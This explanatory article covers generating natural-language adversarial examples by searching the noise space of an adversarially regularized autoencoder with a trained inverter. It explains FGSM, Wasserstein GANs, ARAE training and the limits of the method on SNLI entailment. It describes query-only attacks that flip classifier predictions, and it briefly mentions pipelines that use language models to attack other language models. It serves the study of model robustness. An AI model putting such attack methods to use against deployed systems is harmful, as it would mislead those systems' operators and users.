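# Natural text adversaries from adversarially regularized autoencoders and inverter search

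## Why search a continuous space for sentences that fool a classifier

An adversarial example, or adversary, is an input made from another input to change a machine learning model's prediction. Most early work concerned images. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) proposed a way to make adversaries from sentences too. Their method represents sentences as points in a continuous space rather than editing their words. It takes random steps away from a given sentence's point, turns each new point back into a sentence and queries the classifier with it. Zhao, Dua and Singh, all at the University of California, Irvine, posted the paper in October 2017 and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018.

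The definition above leaves out a condition that many others include. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) required the model to give an incorrect answer on the changed input. Zhao, Dua and Singh required only a different answer: $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original input and $x^*$ the adversary. The two definitions agree if the classifier was right about $x$ and the change to the input does not alter the correct answer. If the change does alter the correct answer, the classifier's new prediction may be correct, and $x^*$ would still count as an adversary under Zhao, Dua and Singh's definition.

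### Invisible noise in images

This gap rarely causes trouble with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for pictures they had altered very slightly. They searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and they found a change that was hard to see for every picture they tried. They could call the new label wrong because such a small change cannot turn one kind of object into another.

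Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then gave a much cheaper recipe, the fast gradient sign method. It adds to the image the perturbation

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training minimises, for a model with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. Taking the sign keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. In the best-known demonstration, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network's classification changed from "panda" to "gibbon".

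Such small changes can fool a classifier because they add up across many inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the output shifts by 7, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

The recipe requires inputs that can change by very small amounts, some assurance that such small changes cannot alter the right answer, and access to the model's gradient.

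### What goes wrong with sentences

A sentence is a sequence of words from a vocabulary, and no word lies a tiny fraction of the way from *dog* to *cat*. Neural networks convert words to vectors (word embeddings), but a slightly altered vector usually matches no word, and moving it to the nearest one that does replaces the whole word. Alzantot and colleagues, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), argued that readers can perceive every change to a text, and that swapping in neighbouring words without regard to syntax produces odd sentences.

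The harder problem is preserving a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), observed that the proper analogue of image noise would be a paraphrase, but that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

Textual entailment, the task on which Zhao, Dua and Singh tested their text classifiers, is a good example. A classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The usual training data at the time was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that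 might be true and one that was definitely false. This gave them 570,152 sentence pairs.

One of the pairs has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators labeled it entailment. Changing *Some* to *No* makes the right answer contradiction, so a classifier that switches to "contradiction" is correct. Changing *men* to *people* preserves the entailment, so a classifier that switches its answer is wrong. Both edits change one word, so counting changed words can't distinguish an edit that changes the right answer from one that doesn't.

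Later writers on text adversaries made this point a requirement. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) treats an example as self-defeating if the correct output changes along with the prediction. Morris and colleagues, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), proposed that a successful text adversary must both fool the model and meet linguistic constraints, which may cover meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and whether a human reader would find the text suspicious. In their tests, human judges found that two leading synonym-substitution attacks, which try to preserve meaning word by word, often failed to do so.

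The correct label is not always clear. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs. All five labels agreed on 58% of these pairs, and an individual annotator's label matched the majority's 89% of the time. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, so if a classifier switches between "neutral" and another label, it may be hard to tell whether it has made a mistake.

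An attacker may not have access to a classifier's gradient. Outsiders can query a black-box classifier for predictions but can't see its weights or gradients. Most commercial translation services work this way, and some models, such as random forests (which take a vote among decision trees), have no gradient at all. Zhao, Dua and Singh therefore wanted a method that needs only queries.

### Autoencoders, GANs and the critic

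Words are discrete, so the method starts with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to copy their input through a bottleneck. The encoder turns a sentence into a code $c$, a vector of numbers that can change by any amount, and the decoder turns the code back into a sentence. In the text experiments, the code has 300 numbers.

Nudging the code is risky, though, because reconstruction trains the decoder only on codes of real sentences. These may fill a small part of the 300-dimensional space, and a step in an arbitrary direction can land outside it, where the decoder produces gibberish. It would therefore help to know which codes are plausible.

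A generative adversarial network (GAN) can supply that. ("Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks, not to adversarial examples.) In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to turn random noise into synthetic data and a discriminator to estimate the probability that a given sample is real. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police. At the theoretical optimum, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

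The original GAN was difficult to train, and *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) traced part of the difficulty to how it measures the distance between real and generated data. Suppose all the real data sit at the point 0 on a line and all the generator's output sits at $t$. The original measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, equals $\log 2$ for every $t$ other than 0, so it provides no gradient for moving $t$ toward 0. The Wasserstein-1, or earth-mover, distance is the smallest total of mass times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. In the example it is $|t|$, so it shrinks steadily as the generator's output approaches the real data.

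Searching over every way of moving the mass is intractable, but there is an equivalent formula:

$$W = \max_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)],$$

where the maximum runs over functions $f$ whose slope never exceeds 1. (This $f$ is a scoring function, not the classifier from before.) For the two points on the line with $t$ positive, $f(x) = -x$ attains the maximum: it scores the real data 0 and the generated data $-t$, and the gap is $t$. In a Wasserstein GAN a neural network plays the part of $f$. Its name is the critic, because it gives scores and does not classify. The critic trains to widen the gap and the generator trains to close it.

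A neural critic only approximates the best $f$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the Wasserstein objective doesn't guarantee that the critic has found that exact function, or prevent mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the data. The plausibility of generated samples is therefore limited by how well the critic can distinguish them from real data.

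Applying a GAN directly to text runs into the discreteness problem again, because the generator is trained by passing gradients back through its output, and choosing a word blocks them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* by running the GAN on codes. (The first author is Jake Zhao of New York University, not Zhengli Zhao.) In their model, the ARAE, a generator turns Gaussian noise vectors into codes. Training also pushes the encoder to produce codes that the critic cannot distinguish from the generator's. Zhao, Dua and Singh used an early version of this model for their text experiments, with 100-dimensional noise vectors $z$.

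### One sentence through the pipeline

The GAN only maps noise to codes. Searching near a given sentence also requires its noise vector, so Zhao, Dua and Singh trained another network, the inverter, to map codes back to noise.

In one SNLI pair from the paper, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". The classifier correctly predicts contradiction. The premise stays fixed during the search.

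1. The encoder turns the hypothesis into its code $c$.
2. The inverter turns $c$ into a noise vector $z'$.
3. The search adds a small random vector to $z'$, which gives a nearby point $\tilde{z}$.
4. The generator turns $\tilde{z}$ into a new code $\tilde{c}$.
5. The decoder turns $\tilde{c}$ into a sentence.
6. The search queries the classifier with the premise and the new sentence, and compares the prediction with the earlier one.

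The search repeats steps 3 to 6 with many random vectors, at growing or shrinking distances, and returns the prediction-changing sentence whose noise vector is nearest to $z'$. Against one of the paper's classifiers, it produced "The person is walking a dog", which the classifier labeled entailment. A person busy at a grill is still not walking a dog, so that prediction was wrong.

The method searches in noise space to stay among plausible sentences. The paper illustrates this with invented data that lie along a curve in a plane, and a classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line. For a point below the line, the shortest way across is straight up, but that leads off the curve to a place where no data could occur. A search in noise space follows the curve to where it crosses the line, so it moves further in the plane but ends at a point that could be real data.

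None of the six steps checks whether the correct label stays the same. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledged that they implicitly assume a small enough perturbation keeps the generated sample in its original class, and replied that gradient noise depends on the same assumption, since a large $\epsilon$ can also push an image into another class. This is true, but $\epsilon$ can be made smaller than the differences an image file records, and a change that small doesn't affect how anyone labels a photograph. Sentences don't allow such small changes. The smallest step in noise space that alters the decoded sentence changes at least one word, and changing *some* to *no* can change the correct label.

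### What the authors wanted from it

Zhao, Dua and Singh searched a continuous space partly to produce fluent sentences. They objected that earlier text methods either produced ungrammatical sentences or needed manual work, and that gradient noise creates inputs a deployed classifier is unlikely to receive. They also wanted adversaries that would help a person understand the classifier. One of their examples is a handwritten "5" that a standard network classifies as "3" once the vertical stroke fades, which is more informative than scattered grey pixels.

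The most ambitious aim was to compare models without labelled data. If one classifier changes its prediction after a short step in noise space and another only after a long one, the second is presumably more robust. Measuring these steps requires only the classifiers' predictions. The paper also proposed using step length as a guide to accuracy.

"Natural" in their title means that the adversary comes from a model of the data. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a nearly identical title, *Natural Adversarial Examples*, for a paper about ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real, unmodified photographs that they selected because image classifiers get them wrong. For example, they downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures, discarded those that their classifiers recognised, and after further filtering picked 80 by hand. These photographs were not made from originals, and finding them involved no search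 through a learned space. People also checked that each photograph shows what its label says, so a different prediction is an error, whereas a generated sentence comes with no such assurance.

Zhao, Dua and Singh ran their experiments in 2017. They tested three text classifiers trained on SNLI, the simplest of which averaged word embeddings, and Google Translate as it was on 15 October that year. Large language models can now write candidate adversaries directly. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) presents two automated pipelines that use them to attack other language models with natural-sounding text close in meaning to the original.

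## How the autoencoder and the GAN are trained together

The search in noise space requires a text model that decodes noise vectors to plausible sentences and neighbouring noise vectors to sentences with similar content. ARAE training targets plausibility directly but only indirectly encourages neighbours to decode alike. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues described the original model in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders for Generating Discrete Structures* (2017), and the same group published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018.

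### The objective

An ARAE has four networks: an encoder, a decoder, a generator and a critic. The encoder, decoder and generator train to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda \, W(P_{\text{enc}}, P_{\text{gen}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\log p(x \mid \mathrm{enc}(x))\right].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss. The decoder is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and it generates a sentence one word at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the decoder gives each word of a five-word sentence a probability of 0.9, the sentence has probability 0.59 and the loss is $-\ln 0.59 = 0.53$.

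$W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the encoder's codes for real sentences ($P_{\text{enc}}$) and the generator's codes for random noise ($P_{\text{gen}}$). The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this distance counts relative to reconstruction.

The two terms compete. If the encoder gave every sentence the same code, the generator could easily match it and $W$ could reach zero, but the decoder could no longer tell sentences apart. Without $W$, the encoder could scatter its codes in any pattern the decoder can read, and the generator might never learn that pattern. One could also train the autoencoder first and then fit a GAN to its frozen codes, but in joint training the encoder also moves its codes to where the generator can match them.

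### Three alternating updates

Training cycles through three updates.

1. Encoder and decoder: the encoder turns a batch of sentences into codes, the decoder assigns probabilities to the original sentences, and a gradient step on both networks lowers the reconstruction loss.
2. Critic: the generator turns a batch of Gaussian noise vectors into codes. A gradient step on the critic widens the gap between its average score for encoder codes and its average score for generator codes. The program then clips every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. In the text experiments this update ran five times per cycle.
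3. Encoder and generator: with the critic fixed, a gradient step narrows the same gap from both sides. The encoder shifts its codes towards lower scores and the generator shifts its codes towards higher ones.

The autoencoder update uses the probabilities of words already known, and the other two updates use only codes, so no gradient has to pass through the choice of a word.

The Wasserstein formula limits the critic's slope to 1, and clipping enforces this limit crudely. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that clipping restricts the critic to some of the functions with slope at most $k$, where $k$ depends on the clipping range and the critic's architecture. The gap between the critic's average scores can be anything up to $k$ times the true distance, so a small gap doesn't prove that the distance is small.

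The encoder receives very little of the critic's gradient. In their 2017 settings for text, Jake Zhao and colleagues scaled the encoder's two gradients to the same size, then multiplied the critic's by 0.01. In *Generating Continuous Representations of Medical Texts*, Spinks and Moens (2018) trained ARAEs on chest X-ray reports and passed 0.05 of the adversarial loss to the encoder to keep the encoder and decoder from diverging.

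Two other settings affect the shape of the code space. The encoder scales every code to length 1, and training adds Gaussian noise to the code before decoding. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 at first, which halves roughly every 13,800 iterations. Because the code has 300 coordinates, the initial noise vector is about 3.5 times as long as the code. Independently of the GAN, this noise forces the decoder to reconstruct a sentence from points throughout a region around its code, at least early in training.

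### Learning the prior

A prior is the distribution from which a generative model draws codes to produce new sentences. The adversarial autoencoder (AAE), which preceded the ARAE, fixes the prior in advance, usually as a Gaussian, and trains the encoder to produce codes that match it. The ARAE also starts from a Gaussian, but its generator transforms it into a learned prior, so the encoder and the prior can each adjust to match the other.

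When Jake Zhao and colleagues tried the fixed Gaussian on SNLI, the model collapsed and produced a narrow range of sentences. Its reverse perplexity was 980, against 82.2 with the learned prior. Lower is better on this measure, which rises when a model leaves out much of the data. Their explanation is that the prior should be simpler than the raw codes but not too restrictive. A generator can adapt to the shape of the code distribution, which a spherical Gaussian fixes in advance.

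The 980 is good evidence that this setup failed, but it doesn't show that fixed priors fail in general. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, found that training AAEs on text was very stable. Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, compared sentence models on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries. An AAE with a Gaussian prior did badly there too, but AAEs whose prior was uniform on a sphere produced more fluent sentences than the ARAE did. They also found that a plain autoencoder with unit-length codes and added noise did about as well as the same model with adversarial training. The ARAE also uses unit-length codes and added noise, so the GAN may not account for all of its behaviour.

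The generator also cannot produce every code. It maps 100 numbers to 300, so its outputs lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside the 300-dimensional code space. Training pulls the codes of real sentences towards that surface but does not guarantee that any particular code lies exactly on it. The inverter still has to find a noise vector for each code, even if that code is off the surface.

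### The total variation bound

The ICML version adds a theoretical result, which says that a low reconstruction loss limits how far the model's sentences can differ from the data. The measure of difference is total variation: for every possible sentence, take the difference between its probability under the model and its probability in the data, ignore the sign, and add these up. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no sentence in common. The corollary states that

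$$\lVert P_{\text{model}} - P_{\text{data}} \rVert_{TV} \;\le\; \inf_{Q:\, P_Q = P_{\text{gen}}} \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q(c \mid x)}\left[-\frac{2}{\log 2} \log p(x \mid c)\right].$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all encoders, including random ones, whose codes have exactly the same overall distribution $P_Q$ as the generator's. To produce a sentence, the model draws noise, uses the generator to turn it into a code, and takes the decoder's most likely output.

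The proof compares the reconstruction loss with a cruder score, which is 1 if the decoder's most likely output differs from $x$ and 0 otherwise. When the score is 1, some other sentence is at least as probable as $x$, so $x$ has probability at most one half and $-\log p(x \mid c)$ is at least $\log 2$. The reconstruction loss divided by $\log 2$ is therefore never below the crude score. If the codes follow the generator's distribution exactly, the lowest achievable average of the crude score equals the least probability that must be moved between sentences to turn the data distribution into the model's. The total variation distance is twice this amount.

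On held-out SNLI sentences, the ARAE's reconstruction loss averaged 2.19. Multiplying by $2/\log 2$ gives a bound of 6.3 on total variation, which can't exceed 2 anyway. The loss would have to fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69, for the bound to rule out any possible value. Another encoder might give a lower loss with the same decoder, but the trained encoder gives no guarantee.

Training also breaks the bound's assumptions in several places:

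- The corollary requires the two code distributions to be equal. Training only penalises their distance, so the generator may still produce codes unlike any the decoder has practised on.
- The clipped critic measures that distance poorly, from small batches, and never trains to its optimum between the other updates.
- The model needs the decoder's single most likely sentence. Finding it is intractable, so the program uses greedy search, which picks the most likely next word at each step, or beam search, which keeps several candidates.

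Replacing clipping doesn't solve the problem with the critic. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) studied Wasserstein GANs that limit the critic's slope with a gradient penalty instead. They concluded that the critic's loss isn't a meaningful approximation of the distance, and that methods which estimate the distance between batches more accurately produce worse samples. Part of their argument concerns pixel distances between images and doesn't apply to sentence codes. But they also argue that estimating the true distance would require prohibitively large batches, which does apply. They attribute the success of these GANs to the limit on the critic's slope, which may stabilize training even if the loss doesn't approximate the distance. If they are right, an ARAE can work well in practice, but its critic's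 loss can't be used to confirm that the code distributions match.

### Why the objective says nothing about neighbours

Even if the bound held exactly and were tight, it would only concern how often the model produces each sentence. A search for adversaries depends instead on what lies near a given sentence.

Shen and colleagues proved that an AAE's objective has no preference about this. Take $n$ training sentences and $n$ code points drawn from the prior, and let the encoder assign sentences to points in any one-to-one way. The decoder can be any function whose log-probabilities change at a limited rate as the code moves:

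$$\left|\log p(x \mid c_1) - \log p(x \mid c_2)\right| \le L \lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert.$$

Then the best achievable reconstruction loss is the same for every assignment. The sentences enter the objective only as $n$ different symbols, so a decoder that suits one assignment can be relabelled to suit any other. "The man is sleeping" could sit next to "The man is asleep" or next to "Two dogs chase a ball" without changing this loss.

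The same relabelling works for an ARAE, since a learned prior changes the positions of the code points but not which sentence is assigned to each. However, the theorem assumes an encoder that can represent any assignment. Some assignments are much easier for real encoders to learn than others. Similar sentences may well end up with similar codes for that reason, but the smoothness would then come from the network rather than the objective.

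A toy experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that an adversarial autoencoder (AAE) does not always give similar strings nearby codes. They drew five random strings of 50 zeros and ones, and made 100 variants of each by flipping every digit with probability 0.2. An AAE with two-dimensional codes reconstructed all 500 strings perfectly, and its discriminator did no better than chance, so the AAE came close to meeting its training objective. Yet strings from the five groups were mixed together in the code space.

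Their remedy was to corrupt each input and train the model to reconstruct the clean original. They flipped digits at random in the toy experiment and dropped random words from sentences. Similar inputs can then produce the same corrupted version, so the model reconstructs better if their codes are close. The five groups separated with this change. In the reconstruction loss Zhao, Dua and Singh give for their text model, the encoder receives the clean sentence, so their training doesn't favor close codes for similar sentences in this way.

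### Perplexity on SNLI

So the evidence for the ARAE has to come from measurements, mostly on SNLI sentences of fewer than 15 words. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means the model's uncertainty about each word is equal to that of a choice among 30 equally likely words.

To compute reverse perplexity, Jake Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences, trained a new language model on them and measured its perplexity on real held-out sentences. The score is bad if the generated sentences are nonsense, or if they are fluent but cover only part of what people write. Forward perplexity is the perplexity of generated sentences under a language model trained on real ones. It mostly measures fluency, so a generator that kept repeating one good sentence would score very well.

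| Source of sentences | Reverse perplexity | Forward perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real SNLI sentences | 27.4 | – |
| ARAE | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| Language model | 90.6 | 18.8 |
| Plain autoencoder | 97.3 | 87.8 |

(To sample from the plain autoencoder, they fitted a Gaussian to its codes and decoded random draws.)

The ARAE has slightly the best reverse perplexity of the three models, but its score is still three times that of real data. The forward perplexities differ more. Regularising the code space roughly halves the plain autoencoder's score, so random points in the ARAE's space decode to much better text. The language model's sentences are even more predictable, with a score of 18.8. Real sentences score 27.4, which suggests that the language model's output is less varied than real text, so the gap between its score and the ARAE's 44.3 is probably not entirely a difference in quality.

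Some samples are fine, such as "The dogs are sleeping in bed", but others, such as "The Two boys in glasses are all girl", are neither grammatical nor coherent. A search that decodes thousands of points will produce both kinds.

### Damaged sentences

Perplexity doesn't measure whether similar sentences have similar codes. Jake Zhao and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first measured the cosine similarity between the codes of sentences only a few edits apart. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was higher for the ARAE than for a plain autoencoder, which is some evidence against the worst case in Shen and colleagues' theorem. But changing *some* to *no* is also a single edit, and an encoder that gives the two sentences nearly identical codes scores well on this test. This kind of smoothness could even make label changes more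 likely in a search.

In the other test, they swapped $k$ pairs of words in a sentence, encoded the result, and measured the probability the decoder assigned to the original sentence. The figures are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Swaps | Plain autoencoder | ARAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 2 | 6.61 | 5.39 |
| 3 | 9.14 | 6.86 |
| 4 | 9.97 | 7.47 |

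The ARAE does worse than the plain autoencoder on intact sentences but better once there is at least one swap. With no swaps, the plain autoencoder's loss of 1.06 corresponds to a typical probability of about 35% for the exact original sentence, and the ARAE's loss of 2.19 corresponds to about 11%. With four swaps, the typical probabilities are about 1 in 21,000 for the plain autoencoder and 1 in 1,750 for the ARAE. The ARAE's probability is about 12 times higher, but neither model is likely to recover the sentence.

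The ARAE often writes a different sentence that reads well. After a swap turned "Pets galloping down the street" into "Pets down the galloping street", the plain autoencoder returned "Pets riding the down galloping". The ARAE returned "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine", which repairs the grammar but drops the galloping and adds a ravine. If the premise were that horses gallop down a city street, the original hypothesis would follow from it, but the reconstruction wouldn't. In another case, the ARAE turned a scrambled "They have been swimming" into "Children have been swimming", a smaller change that still adds a claim about who was swimming.

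The ARAE did better in some cases. It restored "A woman wearing sunglasses" and "The child is sleeping" exactly, while the plain autoencoder left both ungrammatical. Four published examples are too few to show how often the content survives, but they do show that a reconstruction can be fluent without being faithful to the original sentence, and that training the codes to look plausible ensures only fluency.

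The loss of 2.19 on intact sentences means that encoding and decoding may already have changed a sentence before the search begins. The difference between the original and the adversary then includes that change as well as any the search makes.

### Moving through noise space

Jake Zhao and colleagues also decoded points on the line between two noise vectors $z_0$ and $z_1$, given by $\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_0$ (this $\lambda$ is the position along the line). They judged the changes smooth overall. One of their three text examples goes through several sentences about a man or a lady near a road or racetrack. It then jumps from "A lady is outside on a racetrack" to "A lot of people is outdoors in an urban setting", and stays there for the remaining four points.

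The code changes continuously, but the decoder has to pick words, so the most likely sentence stays the same over a range of codes and then switches, sometimes in several words at once. A step in noise space can therefore leave the sentence unchanged or change much of it.

Directions in the noise space correspond, to some extent, to properties of the sentences. From a million generated sentences, the researchers computed the average noise vector for sentences with a given subject, main verb or modifier. To change a verb to "walking", they subtracted the average for the old verb and added the average for the new one. They then sampled 100 sentences from the shifted point and counted a success if at least one had the desired property. Success rates ranged from 70% for "several" to 92% for "man". In the successful cases, between 67% and 80% of the words also occurred in the original sentence.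 This criterion is lenient, and a search that decodes each point only once would succeed less often.

The result supports the idea that noise space has some semantic organisation, which random word edits lack. But the properties that vary there (who is in the scene, how many of them there are and what they are doing) also determine whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, so an adversary found by searching noise space may have a different correct label from the original.

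Classification experiments give more direct evidence that ARAE codes hold information relevant to entailment. With labels for about 120,000 SNLI pairs, a classifier reached 65.9% accuracy when trained on the labels alone, 68.5% when its encoder was also trained as a plain autoencoder on unlabelled sentences, and 70.9% when the encoder was instead trained as part of an ARAE. With only 28,000 labelled pairs, the three figures were 57.9%, 59.9% and 62.5%. But the labels also shaped the encoder in these experiments. The text model used to generate adversaries was trained without labels, so its training did not specifically favour codes that separate entailed from contradicted hypotheses.

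### Longer sentences and other implementations

SNLI sentences are short and simple, and Jake Zhao and colleagues warned that their model was sensitive to its settings. In 2017 they reported preliminary signs that it worked for sentences of up to 30 words, but others had less success.

Cífka and colleagues ran the original ARAE code on their news summaries, once with its default settings and once with settings and training time matched to their other models. With the matched settings, it beat the other models on almost every measure of reconstruction. But when it decoded random noise, human raters gave the sentences an average of 1.68 out of 5 for fluency, where 1 means gibberish. One sample was "Chinese Illinois burned emergency inpower". The default settings scored 2.08 for fluency, an ordinary language model 2.69, and real sentences 4.42. However, the default settings reconstructed sentences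 badly, and raters gave the results 1.48 out of 5 for closeness in meaning to the originals, compared with 3.35 for the matched settings.

An adversary search starts from the code of a real sentence, so the model must be able to encode and decode that sentence accurately. The search then moves to points that no real sentence produced, so the model must also decode those into natural text. Neither ARAE configuration in this comparison could do both.

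In *SALSA-TEXT*, Gagnon-Marchand, Sadeghi and colleagues (2018) trained an ARAE on full news sentences, which averaged 23 words. The ARAE's reverse perplexity was above 8,000, and all six samples they printed begin with "A man", most of them about an arrest or a trial. They were proposing a replacement architecture, so they had little incentive to tune this baseline, but poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large failure.

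Spinks and Moens had more success with X-ray reports of up to 30 words, which are formulaic and so perhaps easier. Their ARAE reached a perplexity of 148.4, close to an LSTM language model's 150.0. A version that also received a diagnosis label reached 125.4, though they described its training as difficult and prone to diverge.

### The version for adversaries

Zhao, Dua and Singh used settings well within the range where the ARAE works. They trained it on SNLI sentences of at most 10 words, kept the noise at 100 dimensions and the codes at 300, and used a single-layer LSTM with 300 hidden units as the decoder.

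Zhao, Dua and Singh's main change was to replace the encoder. Jake Zhao's group had used an LSTM, which reads the words in order, and had taken its final state as the code. The new encoder is a convolutional network with four layers of 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 filters. Each filter covers a window of three or five neighbouring positions and moves two positions at a time, so each layer outputs a shorter sequence than it receives. Zhao, Dua and Singh reported that this encoder produced more coherent sentences than the LSTM, but gave no measurement of the difference.

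The encoder, decoder, generator and critic trained first. The inverter came afterwards, on top of the finished model.

The SNLI figures for perplexity and damaged sentences therefore come from a model similar to the one that generated the adversaries, but with a different encoder and a longer limit on sentence length. Shorter sentences should be easier to reconstruct, and the convolutional encoder may also have helped, so the adversary model could well have better figures. But in a sentence of ten words or fewer, each word the decoder gets wrong affects a larger share of the meaning.

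## The inverter and the definition of a natural adversary

A search near a given sentence has to start from that sentence's noise vector, which ARAE training doesn't supply. Ghosh, Zietlow and colleagues point out in *InvGAN* that GANs in general provide no inference model, meaning no way to get from a real data point to the noise behind it.

Running the generator backwards doesn't work because several noise vectors may lead to nearly the same code, and codes outside the generator's range have no corresponding noise vector. Zhao, Dua and Singh therefore trained a separate multilayer network, the inverter $I$, to estimate the noise vector from the code.

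### The inverter's loss

The inverter trains last, with the encoder $E$ and the generator $G$ already finished. For text it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert G(I(E(x))) - E(x) \rVert \;+\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{JSD}(z, I(G(z)))\right].$$

The left-hand term (the code term) starts from a real sentence $x$. The encoder turns $x$ into its code $c = E(x)$, the inverter turns $c$ into a noise vector $z'$, and the generator turns $z'$ into a new code. The term is the distance between the new code and $c$.

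The other term, the noise term, starts with a random $z$. The generator turns $z$ into a code, the inverter turns that code back into a noise vector, and a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares this vector with $z$. This term has unlimited training pairs because each random $z$ is the correct output for the code generated from it.

The inverter needs both terms in its loss. If it were trained on the code term alone, it could map sentences to noise vectors unlike any used to train the generator, as long as those vectors produced the right codes. A standard Gaussian vector with 100 coordinates nearly always has a length close to 10, so the generator has not been trained on vectors of length 3 or 30, and sentences generated from points near such a vector could be nonsense. The noise term trains the inverter only on the generator's own codes, so without the code term the inverter might perform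 badly on the codes of real sentences.

The decoder doesn't appear in the loss, so the inverter is trained to preserve codes but not words. It could have been trained on words too, because the autoencoder's reconstruction loss already passes gradients from the words of a known sentence back to its code. Applying the same loss to $G(I(E(x)))$ would have penalised the inverter whenever the decoder failed to reproduce the original sentence.

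In the image version of the loss, the generator produces the picture itself, so the corresponding term, $\lVert G(I(x)) - x \rVert$, compares the reconstructed image with the original pixel by pixel. If this distance is small, the two pictures look alike, whereas two text codes that are close together can still decode to sentences with different words. Zhao, Dua and Singh also gave the image inverter an advantage by building it on the critic's last hidden layer, which had already learned features of real images.

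### What the Jensen-Shannon term could mean

For images, the noise term is simply the Euclidean distance between $z$ and $I(G(z))$. The Jensen-Shannon version for text is harder to interpret. The standard formula, which appears for example in TorchMetrics' *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a page of software documentation, is

$$D_{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M),$$

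where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. $P$ and $Q$ have to be probability distributions. A noise vector isn't one, since about half of its coordinates are negative and they don't add up to 1. The paper doesn't explain the conversion, and there are at least two possibilities.

One option is to convert each vector into a probability distribution separately, for example with a softmax, which exponentiates the coordinates and divides by their sum. This fits the formula as written, which averages over individual draws of $z$. But a softmax gives the same output when a constant is added to every coordinate. If the inverter returned $z$ with 0.1 added to every coordinate, its output would be a distance of 1 from $z$, but the divergence would still be 0.

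The alternative is to compare the distribution of many noise vectors with the distribution of their re-inversions. This fits the term's stated purpose of encouraging normally distributed inverted vectors. But the comparison would not depend on which vector belongs to which code, so it would not penalize an inverter that swapped the noise vectors of two generated sentences.

Under either reading, the noise term constrains individual vectors less than the Euclidean distance does. The code term partly compensates, because a shifted or swapped vector will usually generate the wrong code. The accuracy of text inversion therefore depends mostly on the code term.

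### The nearest noise vector that changes the prediction

With these parts in place, Zhao, Dua and Singh define a natural adversary as the solution of a constrained minimisation. Their formula uses the image notation. With the encoder and the decoder $D$ written out for text, it becomes

$$x^* = D(G(z^*)), \qquad z^* = \underset{\tilde{z}}{\mathrm{argmin}}\ \lVert \tilde{z} - I(E(x)) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(D(G(\tilde{z}))) \neq f(x).$$

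The vector $z^*$ is the closest to the inverted point among all noise vectors whose decoded sentence gets a different prediction from the original sentence. Its distance from that point is the latent distance, $\Delta z$. For entailment, the classifier $f$ also takes the premise as input.

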